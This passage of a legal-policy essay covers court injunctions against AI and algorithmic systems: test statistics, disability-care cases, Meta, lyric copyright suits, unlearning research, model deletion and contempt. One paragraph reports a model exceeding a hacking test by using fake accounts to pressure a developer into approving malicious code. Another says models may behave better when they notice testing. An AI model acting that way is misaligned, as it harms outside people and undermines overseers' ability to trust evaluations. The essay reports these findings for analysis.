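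Lawyers on both sides could misuse these reviews. A plaintiff might quote "far from adequate" as proof that the models were dangerous, and the company might quote METR's agreement as proof that they were safe. Jurkovic and his colleagues were saying that the evidence left a good deal of doubt. In court, that doubt hurts the side with the burden of proof, which is usually the plaintiff when someone asks for an injunction. A regulator that can make a company prove its product safe before release would be in a much better position.

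### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a plaintiff says a chatbot gives users dangerous medical advice. The company's expert runs 3,000 independent tests, finds no failures, and calls this strong evidence that the product is safe.

As with the image filter that caught all 300 test requests, a clean result doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. Statisticians often calculate a 95 per cent upper bound, which here is the failure rate *p* at which a completely clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

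(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If an expert tests a chatbot 3,000 times without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.1 per cent, or one failure in a thousand uses. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to ten a day, the expert would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

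The figure of 10,000 daily failures is the largest that the test leaves reasonably plausible. The true number may be zero, so the plaintiff can't claim to have proved 10,000. The calculation is a reason to discount the company's evidence, but the plaintiff still needs evidence of its own. A judge might find the test good enough to justify refusing a shutdown but too weak to excuse the company from monitoring real conversations.

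The upper bound of 0.1 per cent also depends on the tests being independent. The expert may have written only 30 medical questions and run each one a hundred times. If the chatbot answers each question in much the same way every time, those 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the upper bound for questions like these is closer to 10 per cent.

Even 3,000 different questions may not represent how people use the chatbot. Suppose the questions were all short and polite, while 1 per cent of real use, or 100,000 uses a day, consists of hours-long conversations with someone in distress. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fifth of those conversations, it fails 20,000 times a day, twice the supposed maximum, and the company's test would find none of these failures. The formula works only if the tests are a random sample of the use that the court cares about. Otherwise,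 the maximum applies only to the kind of use the company tested.

Test conditions can also make a product look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The runs are good evidence of what the model could do, but Anthropic had disabled the security safeguards it puts on its generally released models, so a plaintiff couldn't cite them as proof that the public product misbehaves in 21 per cent of sessions.

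Some models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the hacking tests, Anthropic and the Institute disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. A judge deciding whether a newer version had made an injunction unnecessary would need to know which explanation was right, even though two expert organisations that had studied the same model disagreed.

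### Two formulas for allocating care

American courts have already stopped governments from using simpler automated systems, and did so without settling every technical question about them. In the two best-known cases, the system determined how much help disabled people would get.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* began after Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities in 2011. The state's Medicaid programme, which covers health care for people on low incomes, calculated each person's budget with a formula that it at first refused to disclose, claiming it was a trade secret. Judge Lynn Winmill granted a preliminary injunction, and a federal appeals court upheld a wider version in 2015. The injunction required little evidence, because a judge could see from reading the notices the state had sent people that they did not properly explain the cuts.

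In 2016, with much fuller evidence about the formula, Winmill ruled that it was arbitrary and violated the participants' right to due process. The state had thrown out most of its past records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on what was left. It had also failed to keep testing whether the budgets were adequate. Winmill ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly and give people better explanations. Idaho later settled and agreed to develop a replacement.

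In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the plaintiffs depended on carers for tasks such as eating and getting out of bed. Nurses had used their own judgment to set each person's weekly hours of care until 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood and the other plaintiffs lost many of their hours. They described missed meals and long periods in soiled clothing, harms that money could not compensate for. Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it.

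The plaintiffs were likely to win because the state had not told the public about the algorithm when it proposed the new rules. A software supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, so some people got fewer hours of care than they should have, but the order did not depend on that mistake. In 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted the rule. The state was still free to bring in another system, and did so in 2019.

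The early orders in both states survived on appeal because the judges could rely on simple evidence of a legal fault and of serious harm. Only Winmill's later ruling required him to decide whether the formula itself was any good. An expert could work through the Idaho formula and see how each answer changed the budget. A judge in a chatbot case would lack that help, because nobody can do the same with the billions of numbers in a large model. But a plaintiff may not need that analysis if the company has broken a rule about notice or disclosure and an order based on that breach would prevent the harm.

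### When AI companies ask for the injunction

AI companies have had mixed results under the same standards. California requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, but the judge refused in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". That made it hard to find that the company had met its "heavy burden" of showing it was likely to win.

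xAI knew more than anyone else about its own data. It could have explained which details a summary would reveal and how a competitor might use them, and asked the judge to keep that explanation confidential. If a developer can lose for want of specifics about its own business, a plaintiff who offers only general worries about AI should not expect to do better.

Anthropic won an injunction later that month in a dispute with the US Department of War. The order restrained the government's ban on the company's products but did not halt or modify any AI system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. President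 Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on March 26, blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's designation and any agency action to carry them out. She required only a $100 bond and delayed the order's effect for seven days. She described the order as restoring the status quo. It did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier by lawful means.

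Under these terms, her order did not depend on who was right about Claude's reliability in military systems. If the Department's engineers distrusted the model, they could stop using it the next day, as they could have before the ban. The order removed only the special measures against the company. A judge who is unsure about a technical dispute can often choose a similar order, one that will do little damage whichever side is right.

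The appeals court in Washington, D.C. had to look more directly at the Department's reasons. It was reviewing a separate decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law, not the statute named in Lin's order. On September 25 it ruled two to one against Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported the majority's view that the Department had "ample support" for the label. Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

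That ruling is little help to someone who wants a court to shut down an AI product. The judges had to decide whether a government department had enough support for its judgment about national security. A private plaintiff gets no such deference and has to persuade the judge that the danger is real.

### The fuller record in *New Mexico v. Meta*

New Mexico's case against Meta better shows what a plaintiff can prove with time and access. In 2023, state investigators created a social media profile for a fictional 13-year-old. Fortune (2026) reports that the account almost immediately received a flood of images, messages and solicitations from adults, and that the investigators said no safety system caught them. A test like this can prove that something can happen to a child, but the state needed Meta's internal documents to prove how often it does.

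After a trial that ended in March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a three-week trial without a jury to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. He ruled that they were in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to make a long list of product changes and keep them in place for five years.

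Some of the strongest evidence came from Meta's employees, who had figures that no outside expert could have produced from the public app. An internal test in 2019 found that teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. A presentation in 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

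Meta's public figures were less useful. The company regularly reports how common certain kinds of harmful content are, but Nathaniel Lubin, an expert for the state, testified that these reports measured its ability to detect problems, not how many there were. A filter that misses most harmful messages will produce a low count, which a reader may mistake for good news. Readers could make the same mistake when AI companies publish the number of dangerous requests they have blocked.

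Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their analysis was too restrictive, and preferred to consider the studies, the documents and the doctors' testimony together.

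Under the civil standard of proof, that was a fair approach, because the state did not have to prove anything definitively. Ward's estimate is still open to question. It relied heavily on a single year's survey of pupils, which can't easily show whether heavy social media use made pupils unhappy or unhappy pupils used it more. Ward did also adjust for other causes and review the medical literature. The estimate also covered all social media, not just Meta's. Biedscheid partly allowed for this by reducing Meta's payment to reflect its market share.

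Under New Mexico law, a judge can order a defendant to prevent future harm only if that harm is "highly probable". Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's practices met this test. But proving the harm did not prove that a particular change would be a workable remedy, and he refused several of the state's most ambitious requests.

| Change | What Biedscheid did | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop most notifications to under-18s at night and in school hours | Ordered it | Notifications have little to do with the content of posts |
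| Hide the number of "likes" from under-18s by default | Ordered it | Meta adds the count itself, so hiding it leaves the post unchanged |
| End autoplay and endless scrolling | Refused | Free-speech and internet law, and unfairness if only Meta had to do it |
| Redesign the recommendation algorithms | Refused | The requests were vague, and would interfere with the business and with protected content |
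| Require stronger proof of age from the youngest users | Mostly refused | A federal privacy law limits what Meta can collect from children |
| Stop sexual or romantic chatbot conversations involving minors | Ordered it | Meta should have expected users to misuse the chatbots |
| Detect new child abuse images at a rate at least 5% better after five years | Ordered it | Police need to use limited resources efficiently |

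The state had good evidence that Meta could design its algorithms differently. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on them, testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, or ask users more often what they valued. But his testimony did not give the judge a number that Meta would have to reach, and the judge rejected the requests as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He refused to appoint a monitor for similar reasons, because the monitor would have had to decide both what to measure and what level was acceptable. The state might have done better with one tested change, such as a cap on how often Instagram recommends unknown adults to teenagers, and an estimate of how much harm the change would prevent.

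Meta had proposed many of the changes he did order. That made it much easier to show that they were feasible, but it also gave the company a large say in its own remedy. He called the age checks he took from Meta's list "far from ideal or sufficient".

The chatbot order is the part closest to the subject of most AI lawsuits, and it had the least evidence behind it. Biedscheid made one short finding about chatbot harm, based on an expert in online child exploitation who explained how adults and teenagers could draw the chatbots into sexualised conversations. He gave no failure rate and did not discuss how well any filter worked, but he ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" such conversations, which allows no failures. His finding that misuse was foreseeable justified requiring Meta to act, but it was not evidence that Meta could stop the misuse altogether.

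The target for detecting abuse images has a measurement problem too. Meta can count the new images it finds, but to work out its detection rate it also has to estimate how many it misses. Biedscheid did not specify how to make that estimate. If Meta changes its method during the five years, the rate could improve by 5 per cent without the company detecting any more images.

Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the safeguards would cover only children in New Mexico, and that Meta had no deadline to introduce them and planned to appeal.

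## Wording an order that engineers can carry out

New Mexico lost several of its requests against Meta because the judge saw no objective way to measure compliance. In federal court, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge who issues an injunction or restraining order to give reasons, state the terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail the acts that the order forbids or requires. The description has to be in the order itself, so a judge can't just tell a company to stop "the conduct described in the complaint."

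### How little vagueness it takes

The rule exists so that nobody is punished for misreading an unclear order, and appeals courts can apply it strictly. In May 2025 Stephen F. Austin State University in Texas closed several sports teams, and female athletes sued it for sex discrimination. The trial judge ordered the university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams until the case was over. In December a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit set the order aside because that word was unclear (*Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University*, 2025). The university had closed the bowling team months earlier, and it couldn't tell whether or by when it had to hire a new coach, or whether it had to enter as many competitions as the year before.

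The judges did not object to reinstating teams in principle. They pointed to a Florida case where the judge set deadlines for rehiring coaches and let the university report anything that would hinder compliance. An AI company would need the same provision, since its engineers often learn what is feasible only after they start work.

An order that merely repeats the law ("the defendant shall not infringe the patent") usually breaks the rule too, but nearly 60 per cent of 143 patent injunctions from 2010 contained such language.

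### A vague order and a testable one

Suppose a court finds that Juniper, an invented companion chatbot, has been teaching teenagers how to hide eating disorders. If the judge ordered that "the defendant shall make Juniper safe for minors," the engineers would not know which dangers the judge had in mind or how much improvement was enough. The company could add one sentence to the chatbot's instructions and announce that it had complied, the plaintiff could demand a fine after the next bad reply, and neither would clearly be wrong.

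A testable order has five parts.

| Part | What the order could say |
|---|---|
| System | Juniper, in every version offered to accounts with a registered age under 18, including later versions |
| Behaviour | Advising a user how to hide an eating disorder from family or doctors |
| Test | 5,000 conversations of at least 40 messages, drawn up by a court-appointed expert and graded by two clinicians |
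| Threshold | The company is in breach if 11 or more of the conversations contain the behaviour |
| Date | First test by March 1, then before each new version reaches under-18s |

The threshold of 11 failures allows for chance. Suppose the judge wants a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand, which means an average of five failures in 5,000 conversations. If the order allowed only five, a product exactly at the target would fail the test about 38 per cent of the time by chance. If a product fails the test only at 11 or more failures, that product would fail between 1 and 2 per cent of the time, and one with three times the target failure rate would still fail about 88 per cent of the time. An expert can work out these figures for the judge in a few minutes, and without them the judge is likely to pick a round number.

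The order also needs a term that protects ordinary use. The easiest way to pass this test is to make Juniper refuse every conversation about food, including a diabetic teenager's question about lunch. So the judge might also require Juniper to answer at least 95 per cent of a separate set of harmless questions.

The threshold determines only when the company is in contempt. A plaintiff could object that it permits ten harmful conversations, but a teenager whom Juniper harms can still sue for damages. A judge who wrote "never" instead would later have to decide informally how many failures to overlook. Companies have agreed to numerical standards before, as Meta did when it settled a federal case about discrimination in housing advertisements.

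Rule 65(d) creates a problem for tests, because if the order printed all 5,000 conversations, the company could train Juniper on them and pass without improving anything else. The judge can instead describe in the order how the expert will draw up the conversations, and keep the text sealed until the test is over. Judges have done something similar in trade secret cases, where they put the secret in a sealed attachment so that the injunction doesn't publish it.

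### Seven commands, from the easiest to the hardest

| Command | How engineers do it | Side effects | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | Suspend the login and cancel the keys that let other software use it | The user loses stored files, and colleagues may share the account | Lost work, and files that the company deletes on schedule |
| Disable a feature | Change a setting on the company's servers | Other functions may depend on it | Very little |
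| Add a filter | Run a second program that checks requests and replies | It blocks some harmless requests and slows the product | Replies that users have already received |
| Restrict use in one region | Refuse connections whose internet address or billing details point there | It catches travellers and misses people who disguise their location | Business lost in that region |
| Withdraw a model | Send users' requests to a different model | Software built on the old model may break | The departure of customers who leave |
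| Remove learned material | Train the model further, or again from the start | Related abilities may get worse | The original weights, if the company keeps no copy |
| Delete weights | Erase the files, backups and derived versions | Every product built on the model stops | Deletion of the last copy, or the spread of copies outside the company |

Even an account lock needs careful wording, since the man in *Doe v. OpenAI* could have opened another account. A judge can't sensibly order a company to keep a person out altogether, because it doesn't check who its users are. But the order could cover any account that the company can match to him through a name, telephone number or payment card it already has on file.

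A company can easily switch off a feature if the software runs on its own servers. If the software runs on customers' devices, the company has to send out an update. Lemley and Casey (2019) mention in *Remedies for Robots* that courts have ordered such updates in intellectual property cases, including TiVo's dispute with EchoStar over television recorders. They doubt that a judge could properly order an "upgrade" that simply disables products people have already bought, since the owners are not parties to the case.

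A company can quickly block access to its AI system from a whole country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the Italian privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data. Such a block stops most people, but anyone willing to install a VPN can get around it by routing their connection through another country. The order should therefore specify which location signals the company has to check. It is a separate legal question how far a court's orders can apply outside its own territory.

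Withdrawing a model is technically easy, but users notice at once. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying users within days. A judge also has to consider what will replace the withdrawn model, because the order may do more harm than good if the company moves users to an older version with weaker filters.

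### Song lyrics and *Concord v. Anthropic*

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* produced one workable order and one refusal. In October 2023 eight music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduced them. They asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to keep its filters against lyrics in place and stop training new models on the lyrics.

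On January 2, 2025, Judge Eumi Lee signed an agreement that settled the request about filters. The publishers had first asked for an injunction more than thirteen months earlier, in a Tennessee court that lacked jurisdiction over Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain the filters, which it calls guardrails, on its existing models and to apply them consistently to new ones. Anthropic may change the filters as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" how well they work. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in detail, stating either when and how it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to. After that, the publishers can go back to Lee, who can enforce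 the agreement.

The terms suit a product that changes often, because they cover models that did not exist when Lee signed and leave the engineering to Anthropic. But they don't describe the filters or give a figure for how well the filters worked. If the publishers complained a year later that protection had weakened, Lee would have nothing to compare it with. The complaint listed 500 songs, so an expert could have tried to extract the lyrics of each one the week Lee signed and filed the results with the court.

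On March 25, 2025, Lee refused the request about training. The publishers had limited the request to keeping the lyrics out of future training, and did not ask Anthropic to retrain existing models or take them off the market. But the ban would have covered every song they owned or controlled. According to the ruling as Gizmodo quotes it, their lawyer "could not say how many songs would be subject to the injunction", and they conceded that the 500 in the complaint were only examples. The total would also change as they acquired new songs. Lee concluded that they had offered Anthropic no concrete way to work out what the order covered or how to comply, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*.

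She also found no irreparable harm. The publishers complained that Claude reproduced lyrics without credit and mixed them with other text, but the January agreement already covered Claude's output. On training itself, Sookman (2025) quotes her finding that the publishers had not identified "any lost licensing deal" or any licence they had to renegotiate on worse terms. Even if they had, money might have compensated them. Lee was also unwilling to protect a market in training licences before any court had settled whether training is fair use, which requires no licence.

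Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm, concludes that the obstacle was a lack of legal clarity, not technical feasibility. This is largely right, although the vague request also created a technical problem. Anthropic told the court that it would be "virtually impossible" to exclude an undefined library of lyrics, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports. A defined library would be much easier to exclude. The publishers could have provided a file containing the words of every song, with a closing date and a monthly procedure for additions. Engineers can search training data for matching passages before they start a training run. The search would miss badly transcribed lyrics and remove some reviews that quote a chorus, but an order could set limits for both kinds of error. Publishers can evidently count their songs, since they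 brought claims over more than 20,000 of them. A federal judge dismissed those claims in November 2026 with permission to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

In the autumn of 2026, Lee was still trying to establish basic facts about Claude's output. She heard fair-use arguments on October 21 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she said she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. Without those answers, a judge would struggle to write a specific order even if the publishers won.

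### Removing what a model has learned

The publishers in *Concord* gave up any request to have their lyrics removed from Claude, and research on machine unlearning suggests this was wise. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained model lose particular information. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the disputed material, which takes months and a great deal of money for a frontier model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, but researchers have repeatedly found that much of the information remains in the model.

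Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had undergone unlearning and briefly trained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. They then tested the models on other facts from the same set, which nobody could have guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. If the methods had erased the second group, retraining on the first could not have brought it back. A court's expert could run the same test on lyrics by retraining a copy of the model on half of the disputed songs and asking for the other half.

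Information can also return by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83 per cent after heavy rounding. The methods had changed the weights so slightly that rounding erased most of the change. A company could therefore pass a court's test and then bring the lyrics back by routinely rounding the weights to save money.

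Better methods exist, but they save less computation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes suppressing the unwanted ability and then training a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. In small experiments on language and arithmetic, this withstood attempts to restore the ability about as well as full retraining did, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Keeping material out of the training data from the start also works fairly well. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), models trained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, although they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

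The choice of verb affects how hard an order is to carry out and check. Engineers can comply with an order that a model "shall not output" certain lyrics by using a good filter, and anyone can test it by asking for the lyrics. An order to "remove" the lyrics needs a definition of removal, a test like Deeb and Roger's and probably access to the weights. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), warn policymakers against treating removal and suppression as the same thing. They add that deleting a text from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce something very like it, since the model may have learned enough from other sources. A plaintiff who only wants the chatbot to stop reciting songs should ask for suppression, which is easier to order and check.

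### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich went further than Lee and held that the lyrics inside a model are themselves unlawful copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA won injunctions, disclosure of information and damages, but lost a claim that ChatGPT had violated authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

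CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* distinguishes memorisation, the storage of lyrics in the model's weights, from reproducing them in replies. The court found both unlawful. The judges inferred memorisation because simple requests produced large parts of the lyrics nearly word for word, which would hardly happen by chance. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for what they asked ChatGPT to write. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run the service, as Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains.

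The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court accepted that material is hard to remove from a trained model but left that problem to the company. OpenAI could keep the lyrics out of replies by adding a filter for nine songs, but they would still be stored in the model's weights. To comply with the storage part of the order, OpenAI would have to make the model unlearn the lyrics, retrain it, buy a licence or move the weights to servers outside Germany. Moving the weights is by far the cheapest option, but the model would still contain all the memorised lyrics.

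The contrast with *Concord* is partly one of law. Lee was deciding a preliminary request, and the publishers had to show irreparable harm. The Munich judges ruled after a full hearing at first instance, and a German copyright owner who proves infringement and a risk of repetition doesn't also have to show irreparable harm. But the wording mattered too, because OpenAI could tell exactly which nine songs the order covered. The drawback is that the order does not protect the vast number of other songs GEMA represents.

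Checking compliance will also take work. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* expects that GEMA will have to prove which specific prompts produced any new reproduction. Since the same prompt can give different replies, GEMA will need dated records of each attempt. An outsider cannot check the storage ban with prompts alone, because a reply doesn't show which country's servers produced it.

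OpenAI appealed, and the case was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. The report mainly covers GEMA's victory in the same Munich court over Suno, which makes an AI music generator. That judgment, also not final, bars Suno from copying six songs or using them for training without permission. It is a small version of the training ban that Lee refused, and an engineer can search for the six songs it names.

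### Deleting a model

American precedents for deleting a model come mostly from settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. In 2021 Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures from its photo storage app to develop face recognition, agreed to delete the resulting models and algorithms, along with pictures it had kept after people closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms developed from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition to watch shoppers, and to delete the shoppers' pictures and the algorithms derived from them.

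These orders show that a company can carry out a command to delete a model and swear that it has done so. They are weaker evidence of what a judge could impose on a company that contested the order, because no court had to decide, after hearing both sides' experts, whether deletion was proportionate. The models were also narrow and fairly cheap to replace. Everalbum had closed its app before the settlement, and the company said its newest face recognition model did not use the app's photos.

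The usual wording would be drastic if a judge applied it to a frontier model. The Kurbo order covered any algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data. A large language model learns from trillions of words, so under that wording a single unlawfully collected diary could force the company to delete the whole model. To keep the company from gaining anything from the diary, a judge could instead order it to leave the diary out of the next training run and pay for the use it has already made. If the judge does order deletion, they have to specify whether the order covers backups, versions saved during training, and smaller models that the company trained on the original's answers. Otherwise the company could delete one file and keep using a near copy.

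Deletion works only while the developer controls every copy. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Many developers now publish weights deliberately. A court can order a developer to take down its download page and withdraw the licence, and websites that host copies may cooperate, but copies on private computers would remain. A developer therefore cannot obey an order to delete "all copies" of an openly released model, so the judge should order it only to delete the copies it holds and stop distributing the model.

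### The order to keep ChatGPT's deleted conversations

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, because newspapers suing the company in New York feared that users were deleting conversations that would prove copyright infringement. The order was very broad and simply worded. Technically, OpenAI only had to stop a routine deletion process and store the output.

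Almost all the people affected were not parties to the case. OpenAI normally removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. The order required it to keep the deleted chats of people on its free and ordinary paid plans, and the output its models generated for many businesses that had built products on them. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were businesses with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. A few users asked to join the case and object, but Wang denied their requests. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June.

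In October, Wang approved an agreement that released OpenAI from the duty to keep new logs as of September 26, 2025, about four and a half months after the order began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs of certain accounts that the news organisations had flagged, as well as the logs it had already saved, which it had to hold with no obvious end date.

Engineers could easily follow Wang's wording, but she could have made it much narrower. She could have asked OpenAI for a random sample of the conversations due for deletion, with names removed, or for only those that contained long passages from the newspapers' articles. Either would have required some technical evidence about what OpenAI could search for, so a complete ban on deletion was quicker to write.

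### Testing "Remedies for Robots"

Lemley and Casey thought one great attraction of injunctions against robots was that a machine would comply once somebody translated the order into code, whereas people and companies often resist. By "robot" they meant any machine that decides or acts through software, including self-driving cars and programs that predict reoffending. This is true of an account lock or a speed limit in a car, but they wrote before chatbots were in wide use, and a language model can fail to follow even an instruction that its maker has written in plain English.

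Their main worry was that a machine would obey an order too literally. If a court forbids a landowner to cut timber, nobody will punish the owner for felling a rotten tree about to fall on a neighbour's house. A machine makes that exception only if someone has written it in, and judges are bad at predicting every situation. So far, people have stood between the order and the machine, and they can ask the court for clarification. Anthropic's engineers, for example, can look at a strange case and decide how to adjust a filter. Literal compliance has still caused trouble. OpenAI's staff understood that a deleted chat about somebody's divorce had nothing to do with newspaper articles, but they had to keep it because the order left them no discretion.

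Lemley and Casey were also sceptical about ordering a system to "unlearn" something, which they thought might be impossible for some systems. They expected judges to have little patience with lawyers who said so. The unlearning experiments mostly support their doubts about feasibility, and the Munich court reacted as they expected judges to.

They recommended that judges order a result, let the company choose the method, and allow time for testing, because code written in a hurry is often bad. The agreement in *Concord* follows the first two parts of this advice. They also saw a legal difficulty in that an order to achieve a result can easily become an order to obey the law. As an example of a sufficiently specific term, they suggested that a car must stop if the likelihood of a pedestrian entering the intersection is greater than 0.2 per cent. This is precise, but the car's own software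 estimates the likelihood. A car with a poor detector might estimate it at 0.1 per cent and drive into someone while complying with the order. A limit on failures in an outside test, as in the order about Juniper, would be better.

They also warned that a court should compare a new system with the alternative to it. A flawed algorithm for predicting crime may do visible harm and still be an improvement on the instincts of police officers, some of them racist. Similarly, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice may still be better than the alternative for people who have no doctor. A judge should have some evidence about what those people will do instead before switching it off.

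Finally, Lemley and Casey thought courts should rarely shut a system down, and only on strong evidence that it does more harm than good and that no less intrusive remedy would work. The FTC's settlements don't fit this test. The agency wanted Everalbum's models deleted because of where the photographs came from, regardless of whether the models were useful. A judge needs to be clear about which reason applies. If a company should not profit from data it took, deletion makes sense. If the model is dangerous, the judge can order it withdrawn and a copy of its weights locked away, so that experts can test it and find out what went wrong. Lemley and Casey wanted such testing too, but in a footnote they define shutting a robot down as destroying all its code, which would make the testing impossible.

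## Checking compliance and punishing breach

The test for Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, shows when its maker has broken the order, but failing it carries no automatic penalty. In an American court, the plaintiff has to go back to the judge and ask for a finding of civil contempt, which usually requires stronger proof than the plaintiff needed to win the case.

### What civil contempt requires

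A judge can hold a company in civil contempt if it knew of a clear order and there is clear and convincing evidence that it disobeyed. "Clear and convincing" is a standard of proof between "more likely than not" and the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court held that civil contempt is improper if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred what the defendant did. A company can therefore avoid a contempt sanction if the judge worded the order badly.

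The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949) that good intentions are no defence to contempt. However, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, doesn't treat a technical or inadvertent breach as contempt if the company took all reasonable steps to comply. Most of the large AI companies are based in California, and they are likely to argue that a chatbot's occasional lapses are breaches of this kind.

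Civil sanctions either compensate the plaintiff or pressure the defendant to comply. A fine of $50,000 a day until the company installs a filter is civil, because the company can end it by obeying. A fixed fine for something the company has already done is punishment. If that fine is large, the company is entitled to a jury and to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

*International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994) shows how easily a judge can cross the line from civil to criminal contempt. During a coal strike in Virginia, a judge issued a detailed order about how the miners could picket, and announced that each violent breach would cost their union $100,000 and each non-violent one $20,000. The fines passed $64 million. The Supreme Court held that those still in dispute were criminal, even though the judge had announced the amounts in advance, so the union should have had a jury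 trial. The obvious penalty for a chatbot, a fixed sum for each harmful reply, closely resembles those fines. An American judge would be safer with a daily fine that stops when the company fixes the fault, or an order to compensate the people it harmed.

### When one bad reply is a breach

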